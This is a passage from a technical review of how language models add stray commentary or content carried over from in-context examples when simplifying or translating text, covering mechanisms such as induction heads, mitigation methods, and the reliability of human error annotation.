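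The organisers of SimpleText also report leftover prompts and systematic errors in extracting answers. Vendeville and colleagues note that removing such text accurately can be harder for whole documents than for single sentences, because some abstracts are very long. In the Amsterdam team's document-level run with Llama, 603 of 666 outputs (91%) had extra content according to the alignment test. Papandreou and colleagues suspect that this is partly because noise is hard to remove from long outputs, and partly because the alignment is less reliable for long texts with many deletions.

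An annotator who sees only the saved sentence cannot tell an extraction error from a remark the model gave as its answer. The annotator can usually tell by checking the raw output, if the team kept it.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask for the answer and nothing else. Briakou and colleagues say in a footnote that the instruction to "output the translation and nothing else" works "quite well", but they give no figures. The WMT prompt they studied had no such instruction.

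Two of the prompts that Largey and colleagues used to train Llama 3.1 8B can be roughly compared. The team asked for simple words and short sentences at about the same school level in both, but required the "Simplification:" marker and forbade any other text only in the later one. The model trained with the earlier prompt produced so much noise that the team did not submit its results, while the later model's output was clean enough to submit. The team also trained the later model for fewer rounds (15 instead of 25), so the improvement could come from the marker, the ban on other text, or the shorter training.

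Some models need less instruction to leave out commentary. The GPT-4o prompt described by Vendeville and colleagues does not forbid extra text. Yet when GPT-4o simplified the abstracts sentence by sentence, its output was only 38% as long as the source, which leaves little room for a remark after every sentence.

A ban on extra text as strict as Condrey's also excludes definitions that some readers of a simplified text need. In translation, it suppresses alternatives that a person might want for an ambiguous phrase. Briakou and colleagues warn that efforts to suppress verbosity may not deal with refusals.

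In-context examples have the strongest measured effect. In Bhaskar and Krishnamurthy's experiments, the share of outputs with unnecessary text fell from 66% without examples to 0.18% with ten, while translation quality scores rose by only one to four points out of 100, depending on the language. The examples seem to have taught the model what an answer should look like much more than how to translate.

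The models at WMT 2024 had three examples each and still refused or added notes. One likely reason is that the examples were too easy. The set that Briakou and colleagues reproduce consists of ordinary news sentences, which don't show a model how to handle a lone emoji or a two-word post. A developer who expects such sources could include one among the examples, paired with only the output that the program needs. However, the content of the examples can also end up in the output.

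Delimiters, which mark where the source begins and ends, should help most when a model might mistake the source for a message or the instruction for the source. They do not prevent commentary on their own, since it still appeared when the WMT prompt enclosed each segment in triple backticks (labeled "backlashes" in the prompt). It is unknown whether there would have been more without them. For models that take instructions and input separately, *Mind the Language Gap in Digital Humanities* found that repeating the instructions in the input gave cleaner outputs, again without figures.

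Another remedy is to write the start of the model's response in advance, though Anthropic's recent models no longer accept this. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) instructed Llama 2 to respond with only the translation, then began its response with "Sure, here's the translation:". Because this preamble is part of the prompt, a program can find exactly where it ends. The method doesn't prevent the model from adding notes after the answer.

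A structured format puts the answer in a labelled field, so a program can read it and ignore any text around it. The prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* requires JSON with one field called "translated_text" and no explanations outside it. Briakou and colleagues similarly suggest keeping commentary and alternative translations separate from the main answer. When the notes might be useful, this seems better than banning them, because the model has somewhere to put them.

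The format does not guarantee a clean answer, since a model can write "Here is the translation:" inside the field. The model can also get the format wrong. In Vendeville and colleagues' collection of 2,659 simplifications, annotators found missing or misplaced formatting symbols in 47. Even a stray bracket that would hardly bother a human reader can prevent a program from reading the answer.

### Cutting the output

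A stop sequence is a string that makes the software end generation as soon as the model writes it, so it can cut off what follows an answer but can't change the answer itself. With "EN:" as the stop sequence, the weather output in *FilBench* would have lost its second question, but it would still have contained the reply "I don't know. It's hard to say." instead of a translation.

An announcement before the answer can also cause a program to cut the answer off. In the CLEF sentence about cookies, "Here's the simplified sentence:" is on its own line, followed by a blank line and then the simplification. A program that asks for one sentence might reasonably stop at the first line break, which would save the announcement and lose the simplification.

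Many teams instead let the model finish and then use rules to remove the extra text. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, a study of how models translate social media posts, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) used a script to extract translations from verbose outputs and identify refusals. Papandreou and colleagues say post-processing played a key role in making their outputs clearer and more consistent with the facts, but 46% of their sentence-level outputs still had something extra at the end.

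Rules are safest when the unwanted text has a fixed form, such as an exact copy of the prompt. They are riskier when remarks share a sentence or a layout with real content. In the CLEF data, the announcement about cookies and the first sentence of the simplification count as one sentence, so a rule that deletes any sentence containing "Here's the simplified" would also delete part of the answer.

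Deleting only the words before the colon would fix the sentence about cookies. It would also work on "I explained the complex terms directly within the simplified sentence:", because the definition of "next-generation model" comes after the colon. But the same rule would damage a good simplification by the Amsterdam system about a treatment for bleeding in the brain, in which "This treatment might lower chances of:" introduces a list of poor recovery, narrowed blood vessels and brain damage. Without the words before the colon, the reader would see only the medical problems, with no indication that the treatment might help prevent them.

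Layout is no more reliable, because the definition of "next-generation model" and the list of medical problems both use asterisks as bullet points. A rule that discards bulleted notes would remove the optional definition, but also the medical problems, which are the main findings. Teams can catch some of these errors by comparing a sample of outputs before and after the rules run, especially outputs that became much shorter.

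A refusal contains no simplified text, so if a script deletes the model's explanation, nothing is left. The 2025 taxonomy counts this empty output as loss of informative content. This removes the topic shift from the error count, but the reader still has no simplified text. A program that detects a refusal would do better to retry with a different prompt or model, or to flag the source for a person.

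## How material from the example gets into the output

In-context examples are the best-measured cure for task commentary, but a model can also take content from them. The prompt with a drone example and a source about autonomous vehicles can go wrong in three ways:

- **Replacement:** the model simplifies the example instead of the source, as in the taxonomy's faulty output about drones.
- **Blending:** the model simplifies the source but adds a detail from the example. An invented case would be "Researchers are interested in autonomous vehicles that learn from an expert pilot."
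- **Run-on:** the model simplifies the source correctly, then writes another source tag, another sentence and another answer.

The taxonomy classifies a run-on as prompt misalignment. The added text may return to the drones, or the model may copy only the prompt's layout and fill it with new content.

Vendeville and colleagues did not count example carry-over separately from task commentary, so most of the evidence on what causes carry-over comes from other tasks. Much of it concerns one-word answers.

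### How a model copies a word

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, components that let the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that completes repeated patterns. If token A came right before token B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again:

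$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B].$$

Suppose the model has written "mimicking an expert" and each word is one token. The word "expert" occurs twice in the prompt, both times before "pilot". The next step works roughly as follows:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" has copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of "pilot" now holds the information that "expert" came before.
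2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "expert" searches for positions that hold this information, and finds "pilot".
3. The head raises the score of "pilot" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. "Pilot" and the new "expert" share no information at the start, so a head in an earlier layer has to link them.

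The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule therefore applies in the same way whether "expert pilot" appears in an example or in a source document. A correct simplification can rely on the same mechanism. If the source contains "autonomous vehicles", an induction head would promote "vehicles" once the model has written "autonomous".

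But literal copying does not explain the whole drone output. The prompt ends with an answer tag, and the word after the previous answer tag is "Researchers", so a model that only copied token by token should begin with "Researchers" and then repeat the example's answer. The taxonomy's output instead begins with "We propose", and it has "mimicking" where the prompt has "imitating". Induction can explain why "pilot" follows "expert", and it helps explain why a text about drones stays on drones, but it doesn't explain why the model started on the wrong document.

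### Copying the meaning without the words

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads also complete patterns whose parts are similar but not identical. Their evidence that these heads matter is strong for small attention-only models, where disabling the heads greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text, but mainly correlational for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle.

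*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about content. It reports two largely separate groups of attention heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads copy the next token, while concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word or name and copy its meaning as a unit.

To test what each group does, they disabled heads by replacing their outputs with average values. Without token heads, Llama 2 7B failed to repeat lists of nonsense tokens but could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Without concept heads, it got worse at translation and synonyms but copied text verbatim as well as before. The separation was less clear in one of the other models, Pythia 6.9B.

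When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads in Llama 2 7B and prompted it to repeat a sentence, the model paraphrased the sentence instead. The phrase "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and other parts changed places. This resembles the drone output, which keeps the example's meaning but changes some of its words. The resemblance is suggestive at best, since only Llama 2 7B had a prompt that called for repetition.

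*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3-8B, an open model. The prompts named a person and then asked for the name. The researchers stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but still let the position where the answer begins attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell".

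In two of the five question formats, the model also often named someone else or gave no name, because attention from the answer position to the right name was now much weaker. When the researchers restored that attention, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again. So the surrounding words had helped direct the model to what it should copy. If this also holds for whole documents, the wording and tags around a source may affect whether the model copies from it or from the example next to it.

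Copying from examples and learning a task from them seem to depend on partly different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. They tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

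Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced it about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed intact. Induction heads mattered more for another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three further models.

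These results count against induction heads as the main way larger models learn a task from examples, but induction heads may still contribute to carry-over. The results also suggest that one could suppress some copying without losing what the examples teach. However, the accuracy figures are for short answers, and a simplifier also has to copy from its source, so suppressing copying might make its output worse.

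### Copying from examples, measured on short answers

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "copying effect" for a model's tendency to give the test input the same label as an example that closely resembles it. Earlier research had found that wrong labels in the examples hardly affect how well a model classifies text. Lyu and colleagues found that this holds for randomly chosen examples, but not for examples that closely resemble the test input. In one case, the test input was a review ending "it's not worth the price", and one of the examples was "This player is not worth any price." The model gave the review whichever label that example had, "great" or "terrible".

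They then put the test review itself among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model repeated that label.

| Label on the identical example | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The bottom row is more informative because a model that classifies well will often give the correct label without copying. GPT-J gave the wrong label to about 16% of these reviews when the examples were randomly chosen and correctly labelled, and to 74% when an identical example had the wrong label attached.

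Repeating the label "terrible" is defensible, though, because the user might want the answer that the examples give for this exact review. The prompt about autonomous vehicles gives no comparable reason to write about drones.

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) uses a stricter measure, counting an answer as copied only if it is wrong and matches the answer to one of the examples. One of the paper's prompts maps words to their number of vowels, with "New York → 2" and "Lyon → 1" as examples. If the model answers 1 or 2 for "Florida", which has three vowels, the answer counts as copied.

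With numbers this small, a wrong guess can easily match an example by accident. That is much less likely in another of their tasks, which asks for the plural of a noun. A model that gives the plural of the example's noun makes the same error as the drone output, but in one word instead of a sentence. Across three such word tasks and three small models (GPT-2 Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B), most errors were copied from the example.

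These percentages can't be used as estimates for simplification. A one-word answer is either copied or not, so it can't blend two documents. When a model writes a paragraph, it has many more chances to pick up a detail from the example, but it also produces many more words of its own that could keep it on the right subject.

### What makes copying more likely

The factor with the clearest support is similarity between the example and the input, which Lyu and colleagues tested in experiments. This is a concern for systems that choose similar examples on purpose. *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) describes one that used GPT-4 to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. For each new conversation, it found the most similar conversations in the training data and put up to three of their notes in the prompt.

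The prompt included these notes, which doctors had written about similar patients, but not the conversations behind them. GPT-4 was told to use the notes "to decide the structure" and not to make up information. These instructions are sensible, but the selection method favours examples whose details would look plausible in the new note, so a detail blended in from an example would be hard to notice.

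A plausible detail can also come from training. *Improving Clinical Note Generation from Complex Doctor-Patient Conversation* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned model listed penicillin as an allergy 31.5% of the time, typically when the conversation had not mentioned any allergy. The prompt had no example note, but if it had included one about a patient allergic to penicillin, the detail would have looked copied from the example. One way to tell whether a detail came from training or the example is to rerun the prompt with a different example and see whether the detail changes.

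The number of examples probably matters most when there are only a few. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, GPT-2 Small converted letters to upper case with 24% accuracy after one example and 96% after two. OPT-350M went from 24% to 72%. Accuracy is not the same as a copying rate, but a second example removes a misreading that the first allows. The example "a → A" fits both "always write A" and "write the capital letter", and adding "b → B" rules out the first reading.

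The drone prompt has the same weakness, because a single example can't show that the subject should change from one answer to the next. A second example about, say, bees would make this clear, although its effect on example carry-over in simplification would need testing. Several examples from one field are less helpful. Condrey's seven medical pairs show that the review changes from pair to pair, but they also give the model seven sets of medical details to copy.

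There is less evidence on the effect of example order. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model repeats the label of the most recent example, and comparing its accuracy with true and shuffled labels. If the model often repeats that label and is equally accurate in both conditions, this would suggest that it follows the format and the last example instead of learning from the examples' content. In a simplification task, one could give the model two examples on unrelated subjects, swap their order, and check which subject appears in the outputs.

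The findings on model size conflict. Ali and colleagues report that smaller models are especially prone to copying errors, but in the experiment with identical reviews, the larger of the two models copied more. The findings may conflict because they rest on different measures. To copy the label from an identical input, a model has to detect the match and rely on the prompt, and a more capable model may do both more reliably.

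### Details from the wrong video

A closer parallel to blending appears when a model has to summarise several inputs at once. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave two or four short videos to nine multimodal models, which accept video as well as text, and asked for a separate summary of each video. Some summaries described the wrong video entirely, which corresponds to replacement. Others mostly described the right video but included an action or object from another, which corresponds to blending.

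To count them, Xu and colleagues first used a program to find sentences whose concrete details matched another video's reference summary better than the reference summary of the video they were supposed to describe. They then checked these candidates against the videos by hand, both for prompts with the instruction before the videos and for prompts with it after.

| Position of the instruction | Candidate sentences | Confirmed leaks | Leaks as a share of summaries | Leaks as a share of sentences |
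|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the videos | 263 | 52 | 1.93% | 0.68% |
| After the videos | 446 | 96 | 3.56% | 0.93% |

Moving the instruction to the end nearly doubled the number of confirmed leaks. The rates are low, but they are best read as minimums because nobody checked the sentences the program didn't select. The number of separate mistakes is also uncertain, since one summary of the wrong video can contribute several sentences.

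Summarizing several videos differs in important ways from answering a prompt with an in-context example. Every video is a source that needs its own summary, and the model has to assign the details to the right one. In the drone prompt, the first document already has its answer, and the model should not write about it. The models also worked from video frames, so a confusion may have come from how they processed the frames rather than how they read the prompt.

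The study nevertheless supports the view that a model can perform the right task on the wrong input. In a related test, the prompt asked for a summary of one video at a time. When the labels counted from zero, "video[1]" meant the second video, but the model sometimes treated it as the first. When the second video was the target, counting from one instead raised the share of summaries that best matched that video's reference by 14 percentage points.

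### Running on into new examples

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) illustrates run-on in a study of contamination, where questions from a public test have entered a model's training data. The researchers gave four base models a few solved questions and one unsolved question from the same test. Generation normally stops after the answer, but the researchers disabled all stopping, so the models had to keep writing up to a length limit.

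Some models answered the question and then wrote more questions from the test, along with their answers, though none of these were in the prompt. After the first question of an algebra test, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next three in order. In a programming test, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

A test question counted as leaked only if the output contained the full question and its official answer. By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the figures were 85.4% and 0%.

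These figures are the shares of each test that appeared somewhere in the outputs, not the rates of run-on. Continuation was inevitable with stopping disabled. The models differed in the material they had available to fill it.

In this study, the model took the pattern from the prompt and the content from its training data. Run-on after a correct simplification of the vehicle sentence could work the same way, in that the model might add a sentence about robotics from an abstract it saw in training and then simplify it. Removing the drone example's content would not prevent this, because the model is continuing the pattern of a source followed by an answer. Setting the source tag as a stop sequence would prevent run-on with almost no downside, but it would not affect replacement or blending.

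### Choosing examples, or using none

The obvious precaution is to choose an example unlike the source, but this can make the output much worse. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers* (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, on writing comments that describe pieces of code. On one dataset, Codex scored 33.4% on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, when given ten randomly chosen examples, and about 65% when given ten examples similar to the code it was describing.

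Part of that gain may come from copying. Similar code often has nearly identical comments, so reusing the example's wording can produce the right answer and a high BLEU score. Two medical reviews may also share much of their wording, but a participant count copied from one to the other would be wrong. Similar examples could therefore help simplification less than these figures suggest, and carry more risk.

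As a compromise, Lyu and colleagues searched a large collection of text for sentences similar to the test input, but used the sentences next to them as examples. These usually came from the same kind of text as the input without being near-copies of it. The examples had random labels, so copying them would lower accuracy. To keep the model from simply repeating a label, they also replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". On six datasets, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.8% with both precautions and 58.5% without them. On three datasets from fields that the collection did not cover, it was 67.7% with them and 56.3% without.

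For SimpleText, the nearest equivalent might be an example from another Cochrane review in a different area of medicine. It would still show the style of a plain language summary, but its drugs and conditions would look out of place if copied into the output. Copied numbers of studies and participants would be harder to notice, so a developer might prefer examples without them, or check such numbers in the output against the source.

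Using no example rules out example carry-over. In *Demonstration Notebook* (2024), Llama 3 8B summarised chat conversations. Its score on ROUGE, another measure of overlap with a reference, was 32.8 without an example, 33.4 with a randomly chosen one and 35.8 with selected ones. A random example barely helped by this measure. But examples also make the output cleaner, which overlap scores may miss, so a developer who drops them may get text about the task instead of text about the example.

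### Keeping the example but hiding its content

Another approach is to reduce an example to what it is meant to teach. A developer could replace "UAV" and "expert pilot" with placeholders, or describe the wanted style in words, but the example may then stop being useful.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, measured a trade-off of this kind in a different task. They wanted Qwen3-8B to propose research ideas on the basis of earlier papers. To produce good training data, they also gave the model privileged notes about a real paper that had grown out of those earlier papers, including criteria that a good proposal should meet. The proposals were supposed to benefit from the notes without mentioning them. The researchers compared several ways of presenting the notes, with 50 outputs for each. The main results were:

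| How the model received the notes | Outputs that leaked | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, without precautions | 100% | 0.836 |
| Compressed to single keywords | 0% | 0.522 |
| Only as weights for the criteria | 2% | 0.701 |
| Rewritten as qualities of a good proposal | 4% | 1.000 |
| Presented as the model's own expertise | 0% | 1.000 |

Compression removed the leaks, but the proposals then met only about half of the criteria. The two bottom rows show that this loss is avoidable, at least in this task. Presenting the notes as the model's own expertise let it use their full meaning without quoting or mentioning them.

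This success may not transfer to in-context examples. An output counted as leaked if it directly referred to or quoted the notes, for instance with the words "the rubric says", which is closer to task commentary than to replacement or blending. The content of the notes was meant to shape the proposals, and the perfect score on the criteria suggests that it did. In simplification, by contrast, the subject of the example should not influence the output at all. Telling a model that a sentence about drones is part of its own expertise could well make example carry-over worse.

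Compression is the more relevant case, because an example without content has nothing that can leak into the output. But a simplification example demonstrates the task largely through its content. The drone pair shows that "UAV" became "drones" and that "imitation learning based" disappeared. With placeholders in both sentences, only the layout and approximate length would remain.

### Marking boundaries and forbidding copying

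If replacement happens because the model misreads which document needs an answer, clearer boundaries should help, such as labeling the parts "example" and "document to simplify" and repeating the instruction just before the source. Results for videos only partly support this. Xu and colleagues separated the videos with either black frames or text labels alone, and neither format was consistently better. Numbering the labels from one did help the model find the second video. This suggests that clearly identifying the document to work on matters more than making the boundary visible.

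In the same study, leaks were more common when the instruction came at the end, which is a reason to test before moving it there. The study did not test an instruction placed both before and after the inputs.

A prompt can also forbid copying. *ISACL* (2025), a paper on models that reproduce copyrighted books, has a prompt that asks for a story continuation "without copying the examples, the given beginnings, or adding extra commentary". This instruction covers both forms of topic shift. *ISACL* used the prompt in its set-up and did not test it as a remedy, so the wording can be tried, but the paper is not evidence that it works.

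### Changing the model or its decoding

Ali and colleagues collected vowel-counting prompts on which a model had wrongly copied an answer, then estimated how much each neuron had contributed to the preference for copied answers over the correct one. They zeroed the weights of the neurons that had contributed most, at most 10% of the neurons in one layer, and used the same neurons for all the other tasks.

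Removing the selected neurons helped most with a single example, raising accuracy at converting letters to upper case from 24% to 51% in OPT-350M and from 24% to 53% in GPT-2 Small. Removing the same number of random neurons had no such effect in OPT-350M, although it raised GPT-2 Small to 34%. With four examples, OPT-350M improved only from 92% to 97%, and GPT-2 Small was already at 100%. The method also improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sentiment classification and counting.

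Pruning requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. It might also impair copying that a simplifier needs to do, such as repeating the name of a drug or the size of a trial. The accuracy tests would not reveal this damage, because their correct answers are usually words that the examples don't contain. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) takes the opposite approach and pushes models to reuse more text from the documents they receive, so that their answers stay faithful. For source-based tasks, the aim should be to make models copy from the source instead of the examples.

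Contrastive decoding aims at this more directly. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) applies one version to summaries. The software computes the scores of all possible next tokens twice, with and without the source, and favours tokens that the source makes more likely. To use the method against example carry-over, both computations would have to include the example. With $E$ for the instruction and example, $S$ for the source and $\ell$ for the model's score, the adjusted score of a token $y$ would be

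$$\ell'(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid E, S) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid E),$$

where both scores also depend on the output so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast.

Suppose that "drones" scores 5 with or without the source, while "vehicles" scores 4 with the source and 1 without it. Ordinary decoding picks "drones". With $\alpha = 1$, "drones" stays at $2 \times 5 - 5 = 5$ and "vehicles" rises to $2 \times 4 - 1 = 7$, so the model writes "vehicles". The adjustment would work less well on a participant count if the source made numbers in general more likely but did not make the right number much more likely than the example's.

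The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the scores, which many commercial services limit or don't provide. In simplification, the words that a source makes much more likely include its technical terms, so a strong contrast could keep the output on the right subject but also bring back the jargon that the model was supposed to replace.

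## How reliably people recognise it

Counts of topic shift depend on people who read an output and decide whether it is still about the source document. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from the test collection that Vendeville and colleagues published with their taxonomy.

### The 2025 test collection

The collection has 2,659 simplified sentences, taken from runs that teams submitted to SimpleText in 2024. All the systems behind them used language models. Ten annotators labelled the sentences, among them master's students in translation and technical writing, and each sentence has one person's labels. The counts that matter most for topic shift are these:

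| Label | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shift | 152 | 5.72% |
| Prompt misalignment | 96 | 3.61% |
| Out-of-scope generation | 418 | 15.72% |
| Faithfulness hallucination | 360 | 13.54% |
| Factuality hallucination | 23 | 0.86% |
| No error | 820 | 30.84% |

The topic shift label overlaps most with out-of-scope generation, which is nearly three times as common, so the count of topic shifts is sensitive to where annotators draw the line between the two. If they had labelled one in ten of the out-of-scope sentences as topic shift, the count would have risen by 42, or more than a quarter.

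The 5.72% share also depends on which runs the sentences came from. In the CLEF 2025 overview, Vendeville and colleagues report that 17 of the 36 simplification runs from 2024 produced whole spurious sentences for at least 10% of input sentences, and 7 did so for at least half. A collection that drew more heavily on those 7 runs would probably contain more topic shifts.

### How kappa works

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. For a rare error this is misleading, because two people who hardly ever use a label will agree on most items whether or not they can recognise the error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

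$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Vendeville and colleagues note that researchers generally regard values above 0.60 as substantial agreement.

Suppose two annotators check 100 sentences for topic shift. They both mark 2 of the sentences, each marks 4 more that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 90.

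1. They agree on 2 + 90 sentences, so $P_o = 0.92$.
2. Each marks 6% of the sentences. By chance, both would mark a sentence with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.94 × 0.94, so $P_e = 0.0036 + 0.8836 = 0.8872$.
3. Kappa is $(0.92 - 0.8872) / (1 - 0.8872)$, or about 0.29.

Although the annotators agreed on 92% of sentences, their kappa was only 0.29. Kappa is the more useful figure for a researcher studying topic shift, because the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 10 sentences that either of them marked.

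But kappa also drops when a label is rare, even if the number of disagreements stays the same. If each annotator had marked 46 sentences, 4 of which the other had not marked, they would still have agreed on 92% of the sentences. Chance agreement would have been only 50%, so kappa would have been 0.84. A few disagreements can therefore produce a low kappa when an error is rare.

The example also shows that a count can be more reliable than the labels behind it. Both annotators report 6 topic shifts, but mostly in different sentences, so a paper based on either annotator's labels would give the same rate. Likewise, the figure of 152 could be about right even if a second annotator would have chosen many other sentences.

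### The agreement study

To measure agreement, Vendeville and colleagues had five annotators label a separate set of 104 items. They chose these from sentences the lead author had already labelled, so that each kind of error was fairly represented. Rare errors are therefore more common in this set than in the full collection, which should reduce the effect of rarity on kappa.

They report Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two annotators, and Cohen's kappa for each of the ten possible pairs. The last column below shows the average of those ten values.

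| Category | Share of the full collection | Fleiss' kappa | All five agree | Average pairwise kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 21.96% | 0.38 | 67.3% | 0.38 |
| Alignment | 5.15% | 0.45 | 76.8% | 0.50 |
| Information (includes topic shift) | 19.10% | 0.02 | 47.3% | 0.20 |
| Simplification | 43.89% | 0.26 | 25.2% | 0.29 |

Information errors have the lowest agreement by either kind of kappa, and their Fleiss' kappa of 0.02 is barely above chance. There is no kappa for topic shift alone. If the balanced selection gave each error type about the same number of items, only about seven of the 104 would have been topic shifts, so a separate kappa would have been very imprecise.

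The set also included eight duplicates to test whether annotators agreed with themselves. Two annotators were perfectly consistent, two scored 0.78, and annotator C scored 0.56. The scores of 0.78 and 0.56 match 7/9 and 5/9, so they seem to be based on nine comparisons, not eight. With so few comparisons, one changed answer moves a score by about 11 percentage points.

Vendeville and colleagues kept annotator C's labels in the collection to have more data, but suggest that users who want higher quality leave them out. Excluding the four annotator pairs that include C raises the average pairwise kappa for information errors only from 0.20 to 0.22.

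The two annotators who were perfectly consistent with their own judgements, B and D, also had the highest kappa of any pair for information errors. It was 0.40, so they still often disagreed with each other.

### Rare errors or unclear categories

Rarity is a poor explanation for the low agreement on information errors, because alignment errors are much rarer in the full collection yet have the highest agreement. The set used to measure agreement had a different mix of errors, but the published figures allow a rough check on that set too.

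All five annotators gave the same answer about information errors on 47.3% of the items. On the rest, they must have split four to one, in which case 6 of the 10 pairs of annotators agree, or three to two, in which case 4 of the 10 do. Between 68% and 79% of all pairs therefore agreed. Kappa was only 0.02, so chance must account for nearly all of that agreement, as it would if the annotators reported an information error in roughly 12% to 20% of their judgements. The same calculation gives 9% to 15% for alignment errors. The annotators therefore used the two categories about equally often but agreed far better on alignment errors.

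The figure of 0.02 may still exaggerate the problem. For fluency errors, Fleiss' kappa matches the average pairwise Cohen's kappa, but for information errors it is far lower. This could happen if one annotator reported information errors much more often than the others, because Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers, while Cohen's uses each annotator's own rate. The pairwise values are consistent with this, averaging 0.12 for the four pairs that include annotator A and 0.26 for the other six. If A did have a lower threshold, part of the disagreement was about how serious a fault must be to count, rather than what the fault was. The number of information errors each annotator reported would show whether A did.

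Unclear borders between categories could also lower the score. Suppose an output explains what simplification is, and one annotator labels it topic shift while another labels it out-of-scope generation. Both have noticed that the text doesn't belong, but their answers count as two disagreements, one about information errors and one about simplification errors. The same happens when one annotator chooses topic shift and the other chooses prompt misalignment. In the CLEF 2025 overview, Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that the detailed labels often overlap and can be subtle even for human annotators.

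Confusion within the category has the opposite effect. If one annotator chooses topic shift and another chooses faithfulness hallucination, the category score counts this as agreement because both reported an information error. The kappa for topic shift alone could therefore be lower or higher than the category's kappa.

Agreement on topic shift seems likely to be higher than the overall agreement. Of the 508 sentences in the full collection with an information error, 360 have a faithfulness hallucination. Annotators have to judge whether such a sentence contradicts its source, which can be hard for a translation student reading about telecoms. They don't need to know about telecoms to notice that a sentence is about simplification instead. The low overall agreement may therefore come mainly from faithfulness hallucinations, which are more common and harder to recognise.

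Anyone with the five annotators' labels could test how much the boundaries between topic shift, out-of-scope generation and prompt misalignment affect agreement, by merging the three into one label and recalculating kappa. If kappa rose sharply, the annotators had seen the same faults but named them differently. If it stayed low, at least some of them had missed faults that others saw.

### What an annotator has to see

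Some disagreements may come from what annotators had in front of them. Recognising the two forms of topic shift requires different material:

| The annotator sees | Task commentary | Example carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Usually recognisable | Looks like a competent simplification |
| The output and the source | Recognisable | Unsupported by the source, but could be the model's invention |
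| The output, the source and the prompt | Recognisable | Traceable to the example |

The taxonomy illustrates the problem. Nearly all of its examples pair a source sentence with a simplification, but for the output about drones, Vendeville and colleagues print the entire one-shot prompt in place of the source sentence.

The paper does not say whether the annotators also saw the prompts. The released records omit prompts, and the 2025 submission format for simplifications had no field for them. If the 2024 format was similar, the organisers would have had to request prompts from each team. When Vendeville and colleagues later had GPT-4o apply the taxonomy, they gave it the definitions, the source and the simplification, but not the prompt used to produce the simplification.

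If the annotators worked in the same way, the 152 topic shifts probably include most of the obvious task commentary but only some of the content carried over from examples. The drone output might still get the label, because an annotator could see that it was about the wrong subject. Annotators would more likely label a participant count copied from another medical review as a faithfulness hallucination or out-of-scope generation. The labels would then understate how often examples cause errors, and a team relying on them might see no reason to change its examples.

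Showing annotators the prompt also has drawbacks. A prompt as long as Condrey's is hard to keep in mind while judging one sentence. Seeing the prompt could also lead to false alarms, because two medical reviews are likely to share stock phrases about the quality of the evidence. An annotator who has just read such a phrase in an example may mistake it for carry-over when it came from the source. Specific names and numbers are better evidence of carry-over than stock phrases are.

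One solution is to mark unsupported content first and identify where it came from afterwards. Error schemes for translation commonly have an "addition" label for content that the source does not support, and some have a "non-translation" label for outputs that do not translate the source at all. Annotators can apply both by comparing the output with the source, without knowing where the stray content came from. Simplification annotators could do the same, then check the prompt only for the sentences they marked as unsupported. Teams often use the same instruction and examples for a whole run, so the organisers would often need to collect only one prompt per run.

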